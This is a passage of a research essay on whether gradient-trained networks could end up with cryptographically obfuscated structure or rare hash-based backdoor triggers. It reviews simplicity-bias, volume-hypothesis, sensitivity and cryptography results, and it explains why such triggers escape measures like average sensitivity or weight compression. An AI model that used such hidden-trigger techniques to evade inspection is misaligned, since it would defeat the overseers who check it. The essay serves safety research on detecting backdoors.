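Simplicity can also be defined by which statistics of the data a network uses. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) reports that image classifiers first rely on the mean and covariance of their inputs, which capture the average image and how pairs of pixels vary together. They use patterns that involve three or more pixels at once only later in training. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) also tests networks on artificial data that matches the real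 data only in its simpler statistics. Networks do well on this data early in training but later lose that ability. The paper also finds evidence that language models learn simpler statistics first, in their case the frequencies of short token sequences.

These results concern the order in which networks learn, so they place no limit on how complicated a network eventually becomes. Large language models train on trillions of tokens, which leaves plenty of time for the later stages. The order does suggest that a complicated structure would usually have to improve on simpler ones the network has already learned. This supports the argument from simplicity only if obfuscation brings no such improvement, which the argument already assumed.

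### Transformers and sensitivity

Most of the networks above are small and of older designs. Large language models are transformers, networks that repeatedly mix information between the positions in a text, and for them researchers have mostly studied a different kind of simplicity. The *sensitivity* of a function at a given input is the number of single-bit changes to that input that change the output. Researchers usually average this over all inputs. For functions of seven bits, some values are:

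| Function | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Always output 0 | 0 |
| Copy the first bit | 1 |
| Output the majority of the bits | about 2.2 |
| A typical random function | about 3.5 |
| Parity: is the number of 1s odd? | 7 |

A function can have a short description and still be highly sensitive to its input. A one-line program can compute parity, but flipping any single input bit changes the output, so no function is more complex when complexity is measured by sensitivity.

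*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compares transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time. With random weights, transformers were more likely than LSTMs to compute functions of low sensitivity. During training, both designs learned low-sensitivity functions first, and the transformers ended up with less sensitive functions than the LSTMs. The researchers also trained both on sparse functions, which depend on only a few of the input bits, with some of the training labels corrupted. The transformers still generalized almost perfectly, while the LSTMs fitted the noise and did poorly on new inputs.

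*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, once inputs are long enough, a transformer with random weights has some inputs at which no single-bit change affects the output. The weight settings that avoid this have measure zero, so a random draw has no chance of hitting them. The paper concludes that the bias is real and does not merely reflect a larger supply of low-sensitivity functions, and it reports that the bias persists after training.

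The paper tests an awkward consequence of its proof. Copying the first bit of the input has low average sensitivity, but its sensitivity is never zero, because changing the first bit always changes the output. The theory therefore predicts that transformers are effectively unable to learn this function, but in experiments they learned it without trouble at practical input lengths. A theorem about what happens as inputs grow very long can be a poor guide to the networks people train.

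The bias toward low sensitivity can work for or against obfuscation. It works against a network whose whole behavior is pseudorandom, like the harmless function in the Alignment Research Center's proof. A pseudorandom function of n bits must have an average sensitivity close to n/2, like a random function. Otherwise anyone could tell the two apart by changing a few bits and counting how often the output changed.

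A rare trigger, however, barely changes a function's average sensitivity. If a function always outputs 0 and we change its output on a single n-bit input, that input now has sensitivity n and each of its n neighbors has sensitivity 1, so the average is 2n/2^n. This is 0.11 for seven bits and about 10^−28 for 100 bits. The loan firm's signature checker also has almost no effect on the average, because hardly any random input contains a valid signature. A preference for low average sensitivity therefore isn't what makes such a backdoor unlikely in ordinary training.

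### Larger models

Nobody can count the functions of a large language model, so tests at that scale examine its outputs instead. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) starts from the fact that almost all long sequences are incompressible. Fewer than one in 500 bit strings can be shortened by even ten bits. Real data is far more regular than most sequences, and the paper argues that networks also favor regularity. In its experiments, language models tended to generate low-complexity sequences, even with random weights.

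*Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) runs a similar test on models that forecast time series, such as electricity demand. It measures which of two possible continuations of a series a model favors. A model should have no preference when the two are equally complex, and any model ends up favoring the simpler one when the difference in complexity is large. The largest version of Chronos, a family of forecasting models, favored the simpler continuation more consistently than the smaller versions did, which suggests that the bias gets stronger with size.

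Both tests measure a preference for simple outputs, which is weaker than the preference for simple functions that the argument needs. A language model may assign a high probability to "10" after "2, 4, 6, 8" and still be a very complicated function, because it must also handle French grammar and tax law. It could also favor simple continuations on almost all inputs but behave quite differently after one secret phrase.

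Mingard, Rees and colleagues are cautious about extending their results to large models. They think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the training procedure adds to the simplicity bias present at the start. If so, the close match between gradient descent and random draws may not carry over to the models that safety researchers most want to inspect.

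### The measures compared

A function can be simple by one measure and complex by another, so evidence that networks prefer simple functions under one measure doesn't show that they do under the others.

| Study | What it examined | Measure of simplicity |
|---|---|---|
| Valle Pérez and colleagues | Random networks with seven binary inputs; a random image network | Compressed length; critical sample ratio for images |
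| Mingard and colleagues (2020) | Small trained networks on images, reviews and ionosphere data | Frequency with which each function appears; critical sample ratio |
| Mingard and colleagues (2025) | Ten-layer networks with seven binary inputs; image networks | Compressed length; critical sample ratio for images |
| *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* | Image classifiers during training | Closeness to a linear classifier, then to shallower networks |
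| *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* | Image classifiers during training | Order of the input statistics used |
| *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* | Image classifiers and language models during training | Order of the input statistics used |
| Bhattamishra and colleagues | Random and trained transformers and LSTMs | Average sensitivity |
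| *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* | Random and trained transformers | Sensitivity, especially its minimum over inputs |
| *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* | Sequences that language models generate | Description length of the output |
| *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* | Forecasts by time-series models | Difference in complexity between two continuations |

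## Where does the preference for simplicity come from, and when does it fail?

Networks with random weights already tend to compute simple functions, so gradient descent may not cause the preference. The cause matters for the argument from simplicity because a preference that came from gradient descent should appear in any network trained that way. If it comes from the network's design instead, engineers could weaken it by changing the design, perhaps without noticing.

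### Training without gradients

A large network can fit its training data and still fail on new data. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni et al., 2023) shows this with a toy network that fits 11 training examples but fails on five test examples, because it was trained on a loss altered to make it fail. Ordinary training doesn't end up at solutions like this, and the usual explanation is that gradient descent is biased against them.

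To test that explanation, Chiang and colleagues replaced gradient descent with a method they call guess and check, which redraws all the weights at random until the network labels every training example correctly. They used a version of LeNet, an early image classifier, with more than 10,000 weights. The task was to distinguish two kinds of image, using between 2 and 32 training examples. The networks found by guess and check did about as well on the test images as those trained by gradient descent, even though such a network can label every training example correctly and get all 10,000 test images wrong.

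Chiang and colleagues proposed the *volume hypothesis* to explain this. Under this hypothesis, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that also work on new data take up far more volume than those that don't, so almost any search will find a good one.

The training sets had to be tiny because guess and check is slow. A guesser with an even chance on each of 32 images would need about four billion tries. For larger sets, the researchers used other gradient-free searches, including one that changes a single weight at a time, and again got similar accuracy. They acknowledge that these searches don't test the volume hypothesis directly.

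Peleg and Hein (2024) argue in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that the close match came from a poor choice of starting weights. They produced 2,000 LeNet networks with each method, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When gradient descent started from weights between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, it averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images, compared with 82.8% for guess and check. When it started from the smaller weights that practitioners normally use, it reached 96.3%.

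Large starting weights make a network's outputs large, so once it gets every training example right, the loss is close to zero, the gradients almost vanish, and training effectively stops. Guess and check doesn't have this problem, because rescaling a layer of LeNet changes the size of the outputs but not which one is largest. Peleg and Hein also ran gradient descent on networks found by guess and check. Nearly all of them improved, although they already fit the training data perfectly, so in this experiment gradient descent adds a preference of its own.

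That preference may matter less with more data. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) noticed that the experiments for and against the hypothesis had used training sets of different sizes. They used a sampling method from physics to estimate how common each combination of training and test accuracy is among simplified "binary" networks. Gradient descent's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. This could reconcile the earlier results, though language models are very different from binary networks.

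### Why simple functions take up more room

A large network usually has many more weight settings that compute a simple function than settings that compute a complicated one. Suppose a task needs only w of the W units in each layer. The weights into those w units must be roughly right, including the weights from unused units, which must be near zero so that those units don't affect the result. The weights into the unused units can take almost any value. Only about w × W of the W × W weights in a layer therefore matter. If w = 10 and W = 1,000, about 99% of the weights can take almost any value.

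Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, turn this idea into a theorem about networks that use ReLU, a common nonlinear step that replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose that a network of width w and depth d explains the data. Now pick a network of width W and depth D at random from all those that fit n training examples. With high probability, its error rate on new data is at most about

wdWD / n,

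ignoring constants and logarithms. Doubling the width of the large network roughly quadruples its number of weights but only doubles this bound. The random draw has no built-in preference for small networks, and nobody needs to know how small the smallest adequate network is.

If the number of examples stays fixed while W grows, the bound eventually becomes useless. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that guess and check itself can deteriorate as networks widen, until it does no better than a network drawn without looking at the data. The proof is for matrix factorization, a standard test case in which a network reconstructs a table of numbers from a limited set of measurements. It covers anti-symmetric nonlinear steps, for which f(−x) = −f(x), such as tanh. Earlier theorems show that gradient descent does well in cases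 of this kind, so volume can't be the whole explanation there. The paper also proves that, for networks with no nonlinear step, guess and check improves with depth until it is perfect.

*Singular learning theory*, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the parameters behave alike, has a more general way to measure this room. Take a trained network, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks,

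V(ε) ~ ε^λ,

leaving out a constant and a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the *learning coefficient*. For a toy network with two weights, x and y, it works out like this:

| Extra loss | Settings within ε | λ | Shrinkage of V when ε falls 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | a disk of area πε | 1 | 10,000-fold |
| x² | a strip of width 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 100-fold |
| x⁴ | a strip of width 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 10-fold |

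If every weight matters separately, as in the first row, λ is half the number of weights. Redundancy makes it smaller. A small λ means the weights don't have to be very precise, and specifying them accurately enough takes about λ log₂(1/ε) bits. This links volume to description length. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) prove in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that a model and n training examples can be encoded together with a code only about λ log n longer than the one you would use for the examples if you already knew their true source.

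They then checked whether λ predicts how well real networks compress, using Pythia, a family of open language models. They took models at various points in training and rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5. Models with a higher estimated λ needed finer rounding, and the relationship was almost linear over a large range of training steps (R² = 0.98). The models had up to 6.9 billion weights, far more than in the experiments that count functions. But nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer, and the estimates depend on settings the researchers choose.

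Two sets of weights that compute the same function can have different learning coefficients (λ), so a bias toward low λ, unlike a bias toward low Kolmogorov complexity, could make obfuscation less likely. If an obfuscated network needed thousands of weights at exact values to perform its ordinary task, it would have a high λ, and random draws of weights would rarely produce it.

The loss only reflects behavior on the training data. While a backdoor is dormant, changing its weights raises the loss only if the change makes it misfire on ordinary inputs, so most of those weights count as free. A network with a backdoor could therefore have nearly the same λ as one without. Working backdoors may occupy only a tiny fraction of the possible settings of those free weights, but λ doesn't measure that fraction. The rounding experiment couldn't have detected a backdoor either, because it tolerated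 a large rise in the loss.

Training can also favor some regions of weight space beyond what their size would suggest. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) separates the two effects. For any two regions A and B,

log [P(A) / P(B)] = log [volume of A / volume of B] + log [density in A / density in B].

The odds that training ends in one region of parameter space rather than another depend on each region's volume, meaning its probability under a random draw, and its density, meaning how strongly training concentrates there relative to that draw. The strong form of the volume hypothesis implies that two regions with the same training loss have the same density, so only their volumes matter. A weaker form only requires the difference in volume to outweigh the difference in density. The argument that obfuscated networks are rare needs plain networks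 to have far more volume than obfuscated ones among those that fit the data, and it needs training not to cancel that advantage. None of these experiments measured volume or density for obfuscated networks.

### The design sets the bias

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, looked at what networks compute before any training. They assigned random weights to networks with two inputs and recorded the output at each point of a grid, which turns each function into a grayscale picture. A smooth gradient is simple, and a picture like television static is complex. They measured complexity by the frequencies in the picture, the order of the polynomials needed to approximate it, and its compressed length. The three measures mostly agreed.

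With ReLU, virtually every random network computed a simple function, however deep it was and however large its weights were. With tanh or sine waves as the nonlinear step, complexity rose dramatically with depth and with larger weights. Other parts of the design mattered too:

| Part of the design | Effect on complexity |
|---|---|
| ReLU and similar nonlinear steps | Lower |
| Layer normalization, which rescales each layer's values to a standard range | Lower |
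| Residual connections, which let values skip past a layer | Lower |
| Width | None |
| Larger weights | Higher, except with ReLU or layer normalization |
| Depth | Higher, except with ReLU or residual connections |
| Multiplying internal values together, as attention does | Higher |

A transformer contains parts from both ends of this table. Teney and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences from untrained copies of GPT-2, an early language model, and found that they were fairly repetitive. Replacing the model's nonlinear step with tanh or a sine function made the sequences less repetitive.

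They also built a network with no preference among frequencies, so its random functions look like static. Gradient descent can train this network, but neither gradient descent nor guess and check makes it generalize. Chiang and colleagues' result therefore depends on their network's random functions already being simple.

In another test, Teney and colleagues took a network design that favors simple functions and started gradient descent from weights that computed a complicated one. The trained networks didn't end up complicated, which suggests that ordinary training may remove some initial complicated structure. Training wouldn't necessarily stop an attacker, though, since Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to build networks that gradient descent never changes.

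The ReLU result also bears on another problem. Complicated functions vastly outnumber simple ones, so a network may usually compute a complicated one even if each simple one is more likely. Similarly, if a coin lands heads only 1% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all tails, which is also the simplest. But the probability of that sequence is only about 1 in 23,000, and a typical run has around ten heads scattered through it.

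A bound on the probability of each single function doesn't determine whether simple or complex functions are more likely overall, and in the experiments with seven-bit functions either could be. Teney and colleagues measured the whole distribution and found that for ReLU networks almost all of it is simple. But they mostly used networks with two inputs, and "simple" there mainly means smooth.

You can also try to answer the question for trained networks from two assumptions. If gradient descent usually finds simple functions, and if it finds each function about as often as random sampling from the networks that fit the training data would, then simple functions must take up most of the parameter space those networks occupy. The second assumption has some support, though Peleg and Hein's results weaken it. The first is based on the tasks that researchers happened to try.

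### When the simplest function is the wrong one

Sometimes the preference for simplicity is so strong that networks ignore useful information. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment with images made by stacking a handwritten digit and a photograph. Every image in one class combined a 0 with a car, and every image in the other combined a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to tell the classes apart.

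To find out which half a network uses, you can shuffle one half among the images so that it no longer matches the label. Accuracy drops to 50% if the network relied entirely on that half, and stays the same if the network ignored it. Shah and colleagues found that networks rely exclusively on the simplest feature, even when the complex ones predict the label just as well.

They also used artificial data, where they could measure a feature's simplicity by how many thresholds it takes to separate the classes. The simplest feature needs one, while a feature with five alternating bands needs four. They prove that when a network with one hidden layer is trained on data containing a simple feature and a three-band feature, gradient descent puts nearly all the weight on the simple one.

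The networks still relied on the simple feature when it was made unreliable, so that a classifier using it alone could get at most 95% right, even though the banded features still allowed 100%. Neither training several networks together nor training on deliberately altered inputs fixed this.

The simplicity bias in these results makes the learned function worse, but it supports the argument from simplicity. With enough data, even a tiny improvement in prediction can outweigh an ideal Bayesian learner's penalty for a complicated structure, but Shah and colleagues' networks failed to learn structure that would have raised accuracy by five points. A structure hard enough for gradient descent to find might therefore never appear, even if it would slightly improve predictions.

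On other tasks, a ReLU network fits the training data but learns the wrong rule. Teney and colleagues trained networks to add up a list of whole numbers, divide by M and report whether the remainder was in the lower half of its range. The smaller M is, the more often the answer flips as the sum increases. The ReLU network learned the rule for M = 10. For M = 7 and M = 4, it could get every training example right but failed on new ones. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions after the researchers adjusted them to favor more complicated functions.

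Teney, Jiang and colleagues later used an algorithm to learn the nonlinear step itself (*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, 2025). For image tasks, the learned step was nearly identical to the standard choices. For several other tasks, the learned steps favored more complicated functions and performed better. If developers adopt designs like these, they will weaken the preference for simplicity that the argument depends on.

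The remainder task also shows that this preference isn't a preference for short programs, since the same short program solves M = 4 and M = 10 with only one number changed. Some AI safety researchers worry that a learner that preferred short programs would be dangerous, because a short program could contain a scheming agent. Their hope for neural networks depends on networks not having that preference. If they're right that networks don't, calculations that penalize a network for each extra bit of program length, like the 2^−500 figure, don't describe the networks people train.

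### Data that no simple function fits

In 2017, Zhang and colleagues found that an image network could reach perfect training accuracy on CIFAR-10 whether the labels were correct or random, as Peleg and Hein recount. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten categories, so a random labeling contains about 166,000 bits of information, and almost certainly no program much shorter than that could reproduce it. A simplicity bias can only favor the simpler functions among those that training can reach and that fit the data. If all of those are complicated, the network will be complicated too.

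The coding result from singular learning theory suggests why data can easily override the preference for simplicity. The extra bits needed to encode a more complicated model grow only as λ log n, while the bits saved by better predictions grow in proportion to n. Over a trillion tokens, structure that raises λ by 100 adds only about 4,000 bits, which a tiny improvement per token would offset. Gradient descent may still miss that improvement, as it did in Shah and colleagues' experiments.

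A network can follow a simple rule on nearly all inputs and still make arbitrary exceptions. Madhow and Wang extend their theorem to data in which an adversary has changed m of the n labels. A random network that fits all the labels, including the false ones, still has an error rate of at most about W(wD + m)d/n. If m is small enough compared with n, the network is right almost everywhere. Their proof takes the small network that computes the true rule and attaches a component that adds a narrow spike at each altered example. The proof only requires that this component be possible, so nobody has to build it into the trained network.

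The first premise of the argument therefore holds only in a narrower form. Training networks of ReLU-like units tends to find smooth functions among those that fit the data, but these functions can be as complicated as the data requires. Random labels make a network memorize, and a task based on remainders requires a function whose output flips often, but fitting such data doesn't require the network's computation to be obfuscated.

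## Can a short program be cryptographically hard to analyze?

The second premise of the argument from simplicity is that a cryptographically obfuscated network needs a much longer description than a plain network that fits the data equally well. If description length means Kolmogorov complexity, this premise is wrong. Many cryptographic programs are short, and even a very large obfuscated program has a short description, because you can describe it by giving the original program and the obfuscator.

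### Cryptography in a few lines

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient method can tell from coin flips. One well-known generator starts with a number x and a fixed number N, the product of two large primes of a suitable kind. At each step, it replaces x with the remainder of x² divided by N and outputs the last binary digit of the new x. This takes about three lines of code, and anyone who could efficiently tell the output from coin flips could also factor N. Levin (2003), in *The Tale of One-Way Functions*, describes a general method. Every one-way function can be given a "hard-core bit", which is easy to compute from the input, but guessing it from the output is as hard as recovering the whole input. If the function also permutes its inputs, applying it repeatedly and outputting the bit each time gives a generator.

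Ciphers and hash functions in practical use aren't much longer, and compact versions fit in a few hundred bytes. (A hash function turns an input into a short value of fixed length, in such a way that nobody can feasibly find an input with a chosen value.)

Pseudorandom functions can be short too. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, in *How to Construct Random Functions*, showed how to make one from any one-way function and a random key. The construction uses a generator that doubles the length of its seed:

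1. Start with the key as the current value.
2. Stretch the current value to twice its length and cut the result in half.
3. Keep the left half if the next bit of the input is 0, and the right half if it is 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the input runs out, then output the current value.

A table of this function's outputs for 256-bit inputs would have 2^256 rows, but the key and a page of code fully describe the function. In *How to Construct Pseudorandom Permutations from Pseudorandom Functions*, Luby and Rackoff showed how to turn such functions into block ciphers, which scramble blocks of text reversibly.

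If one-way functions exist, some short program computes one. Levin found a "universal" function that is one-way if any function is. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) sketches how it works. The function reads the first part of its input as a program M and the rest as an input x, and outputs M(x). The program part has only about log n bits, so a random input picks any particular program of that length with probability about 1/n. Some inputs therefore pick a program that computes a one-way function, and the universal function is hard to invert on those inputs. A standard method then turns a function that is sometimes hard to invert into one that is almost always hard to invert.

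Levin also gave a version based on tiles whose marked corners must match where they touch. *New Combinatorial Complete One-Way Functions* (2008) restates it with marked edges. Roughly, the function takes some tiles and the bottom row of a square, fills in the square, and outputs the top row.

These universal functions are only of theoretical interest. If the shortest one-way function needed a 200-bit program, Levin's original function would not include it until inputs were about 2^200 bits long. Real ciphers are better evidence that cryptographic programs can be short in practice.

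A short program is usually easy to read, even when questions about its behavior are hard to answer. For example, a program might output 1 if the hash of its input equals some fixed value, and 0 otherwise. As with the loan firm's signature checker, a reader can see that the program has a trigger but not which inputs set it off.

### How much description obfuscation adds

Suppose that an obfuscator O rewrites a program P with the help of some random coin flips r. The result, O(P, r), may be gigantic, but a much shorter program can print it by storing P, O and r and then running O. Therefore

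K(O(P, r)) ≤ K(P) + K(O) + |r| + c.

|r| is the number of coin flips, and c is a small constant for the instructions that join the pieces. K here is the length of the shortest program that prints the obfuscated code itself, so the inequality is about implementations, as the second premise requires.

An obfuscator may flip a great many coins, which would make |r| large. But it can use a pseudorandom generator G to expand them from a short seed s, and then

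K(O(P, G(s))) ≤ K(P) + K(O) + K(G) + |s| + c.

The obfuscation stays secure, because anyone who could efficiently break it only when the coin flips came from G could also efficiently tell G's output from real coin flips.

In the earlier example, obfuscation expands a program from a thousand gates to around 10^15. Listing the original gates and their connections takes about 22,000 bits. If the code for the obfuscator and the generator takes 100 kilobytes, or 800,000 bits, and the seed has 256 bits, then the obfuscated program can be described in less than a million bits, or about a billionth of a bit per gate. The huge growth that cryptographers report is in the program's size, and its description length grows far less.

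The slow, exhaustive method of indistinguishability obfuscation adds even less to the description, because it needs no randomness and can be specified in a page of code.

Under a 2^−K prior, 800,000 extra bits would still make obfuscated networks extremely unlikely, though that prior may be much steeper than gradient descent's actual preference. The seed's 256 bits don't make them any less likely, because any seed would do. But this is a much weaker claim than the original premise, because the number of extra bits stays the same however large the network is. In a network of a trillion 16-bit weights, it is one twenty-millionth of the space the weights occupy. Hiding one trigger input doesn't need a general obfuscator, only a hash function and a comparison, which together take just a few thousand bits.

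### Descriptions that take long to unpack

Trained networks can have very short descriptions too. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at ARC, gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero had no training set, so the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine every weight. A description of an obfuscated AlphaZero would only need to add the obfuscator and another seed.

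AlphaZero's short description doesn't help much to explain how the network plays, because you would have to repeat the whole training run to get the network from it. The ARC post suggests supplementing the description with a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before. Together these might reveal the network's structure. The author calls this part of the research half-baked and says ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single nontrivial example.

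Time-bounded complexity, written K^t(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, where t depends on the length of x. The time limit rules out the exhaustive obfuscator but not the efficient ones. The output of an efficient obfuscator has a short description that runs fairly quickly, so the second premise still fails under a reasonable time limit. Cryptography relies on processes that are easy to run forward and hard to reverse, and K^t limits only the time taken to run them forward.

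Levin recalls that he and Andrei Kolmogorov proved in 1967 that two objects contain approximately equal amounts of information about each other. The product of two primes, for example, contains all the information about the primes, since a short program can recover them by trying every possible divisor. The symmetry depends on allowing that exhaustive search. According to *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024), earlier work showed that the symmetry fails for time-bounded complexity if one-way functions exist. The weights of an obfuscated network similarly contain all the information about its hidden behavior, so a measure of information that ignores time does not distinguish that behavior from behavior that is easy to find.

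### Measuring description length is hard

An inspector might hope to recognize an obfuscated network by how far its weights can be compressed. Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t, the time-bounded description length of a string, is "mildly hard on average" to compute. This means that for some polynomial p, every efficient algorithm gets K^t wrong on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings, once n is large enough. The result holds for every polynomial time limit t(n) ≥ (1 + ε)n, where ε is any positive constant.

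One-way functions make K^t hard to compute because they can be used to build pseudorandom generators. A generator's output has a low K^t, since the seed and the generator's code are enough to print it, while a truly random string almost certainly has a high one. An efficient algorithm that always computed K^t correctly could therefore tell the two apart and break the generator.

An algorithm that sometimes errs is harder to handle, because the outputs of an ordinary generator are so rare among all strings that the algorithm could be wrong about every one of them and still be right about almost all strings. Liu and Pass therefore use a generator that adds only about log n bits to its seed and loses very little of the seed's randomness. Its outputs are common enough that an algorithm with a very low error rate must get many of them right.

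The proof of the other direction uses a function that takes a number ℓ and a string of bits, runs the first ℓ bits as a program for t steps, and outputs ℓ together with whatever the program printed. Inverting it on ℓ and a string z means finding a program of length ℓ that prints z. Someone who could usually do this could find K^t(z) by trying every ℓ and taking the smallest one that worked. So if K^t is hard to compute, the function is hard to invert.

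K^t is easy to estimate roughly for most strings. For any constant d, an algorithm that always answers n is right to within d log n bits for all but about 1/n^d of n-bit strings, because very few strings can be compressed by more than that. The hard part is spotting the exceptions. Liu and Pass show that any efficient algorithm that did this even slightly better than the trivial answer could break one-way functions.

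*Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) interprets the theorem as a limit on what efficient procedures can learn about a string's shortest description from the string alone. The theorem is about uniformly random strings, which trained weights aren't, so it doesn't prove that the inspector would fail on a real network. But failing to compress a network's weights wouldn't show that they have no short description.

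Cryptography also limits what kind of simplicity bias gradient descent can have. A training procedure that always found the shortest fast program fitting its data would break pseudorandom functions. Given enough examples from such a function, it would find a program not much longer than the key. A program that short can't fit so many examples by luck, so it would almost certainly predict new outputs as well. Gradient descent runs efficiently, so if one-way functions exist, it can't be such a procedure. It can favor short programs only when they are easy enough to find, so a prior of 2^−K can't describe it in general.

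### Sensitivity and the rare trigger

The best reply is to measure simplicity by sensitivity instead of program length. Transformers are biased toward functions of low sensitivity, and ciphers are highly sensitive, since flipping one input bit should change about half the output bits. This bias should therefore keep networks from learning ciphers, however short the ciphers' code is.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, offer an explanation for this preference. They consider what happens when all of a transformer's weights (apart from those that encode position) receive a tiny random nudge. For a function f whose outputs are always 1 or −1, they prove that the mean squared change in the output is at least about

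(average sensitivity of f on n-bit inputs) / n

once the inputs are long enough, however small the nudge is. The transformer must be wide compared with its depth, as large language models are. For parity the ratio is 1, the same error as if the network answered 0 every time. For a pseudorandom function it is about 1/2. Weights that compute either function are therefore isolated, because almost all of their close neighbors compute something quite different.

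In experiments on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, this sharpness grew steadily with length for parity. It was orders of magnitude lower and grew little for majority, copying the first bit and averaging the bits. When transformers learned parity on 25-bit inputs, the loss suddenly fell to zero exactly when the sharpness jumped.

The barrier disappears if the model can write down intermediate steps. It can find the parity of a long string by updating a running answer one bit at a time, so each step depends on only two bits. Hahn and Rofin found that sharpness stayed low with this approach, even at lengths of around 300. A language model that reasons in text could presumably work through a hash in the same way, although anyone reading the text could see its steps.

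The reply works well against a network whose whole output is pseudorandom, but not against a trigger that only one input sets off, which barely changes average sensitivity. A hash trigger escapes it too, although a great many inputs can set it off. Take any yes-or-no function of 256-bit inputs, and flip its answer only where a hash of the input equals one particular 128-bit value. If the hash spreads its inputs evenly, this changes a fraction 2^−128 of them. Each changed input shifts its own sensitivity by at most 256 and that of each of its 256 neighbors by at most 1, so the average moves by at most

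2 × 256 × 2^−128 = 2^−119,

or about 10^−36.

The theorem in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* doesn't exclude such a trigger either. It rules out only functions with fewer than a certain power of the input length of insensitive inputs (those where no single-bit change affects the output). Majority has exponentially many such inputs, so the theorem doesn't rule it out, and transformers learn it reliably. If the original function has exponentially many insensitive inputs, adding the trigger removes hardly any of them. The paper leaves open whether many insensitive inputs are enough to make a function learnable.

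The trigger also doesn't have to make the network's output fragile. A small change to the weights could corrupt the hash that the network must compute internally, but the corrupted hash would normally still almost never equal the chosen value, so the output would stay the same on nearly every input. For the same reason, training does nothing to keep the hash intact. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and could destroy the trigger without raising the training loss.

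If the original function is short and insensitive, so is the version with the trigger. Gradient descent is unlikely to build the trigger because both versions have exactly the same training loss unless a training input activates it. The chance that even one of ten trillion random training inputs would do so is about 3 × 10^−26.

### Can gradient descent get there?

Gradient descent can't learn a pseudorandom function from examples, since no efficient method can, but it might conceivably arrive at one that nobody specified. One conjecture is that the loss oscillates so wildly around weights that compute such a function that gradient descent gets stuck in local minima or needs more than a polynomial number of steps to reach them. Nobody has proved this. Hahn and Rofin's theorem is consistent with the conjecture, but it describes the shape of the loss, not the path of training. It also covers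 only very long inputs and transformers in which every position can attend to the whole input, unlike those that generate text.

Even if the conjecture is right, it covers only networks whose whole output is pseudorandom. The weights that implement a rare trigger hardly affect the loss, so gradient descent wouldn't get stuck on the way to such a trigger, but nothing would push it toward one.

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, show that what gradient descent can learn depends heavily on how it is set up. Their main example is the parity of an unknown subset of the input bits. An ordinary algorithm can identify the subset quickly by solving linear equations. Gradient descent instead checks whether slightly altered networks match the target better. This gives it almost nothing to go on, because different parities are completely uncorrelated.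 They measure the problem by *cross-predictability*,

CP = E[(E_X[F(X)F′(X)])²],

where F and F′ are two functions drawn at random from the class, with outputs of 1 or −1, and X is a random input. If CP is tiny, knowing one function in the class tells you almost nothing about another. For random parities it is 2^−n.

When gradient descent tries to learn a parity by averaging over all possible inputs, their contributions to the gradient nearly cancel, and a tiny amount of noise hides what is left. Abbe and Sandon prove that it then fails to learn parities of n-bit inputs in fewer than 2^(n/10) steps if the noise has a variance of at least 2^(−n/10). The theorem also requires limits on the step size and the size of the gradients, and a large enough n. For 256-bit inputs, 2^(n/10) would be about 50 million steps.

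The result reverses when each step uses a single example. Abbe and Sandon prove that stochastic gradient descent can then learn anything that some efficient algorithm can learn from examples, to nearly the same accuracy, if it starts from the right weights. The same starting weights work for every function in the class being learned. They effectively turn the network into a computer. Some parts do the calculations and are arranged so that training doesn't change them. In other parts, training changes particular weights in a controlled way, so they serve as writable memory. The method still works with a small amount of noise.

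An efficient algorithm could also learn a task, pick a secret key at random and add a hash trigger to the function it learned, with almost no loss of accuracy. By the same construction, gradient descent should be able to run that algorithm from suitable starting weights, so it is not inherently incapable of building cryptographic structure. But someone would have to design those starting weights, so the structure would again come from a designer.

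Ordinary training starts from random weights and averages gradients over large batches, which is closer to the conditions under which Abbe and Sandon prove failure. They also prove that single-example training fails on parities if the starting weights and updates are noisy enough. They conjecture that, even without added noise, both large-batch and single-example training from random starting weights fail on any target that random networks almost never correlate with.

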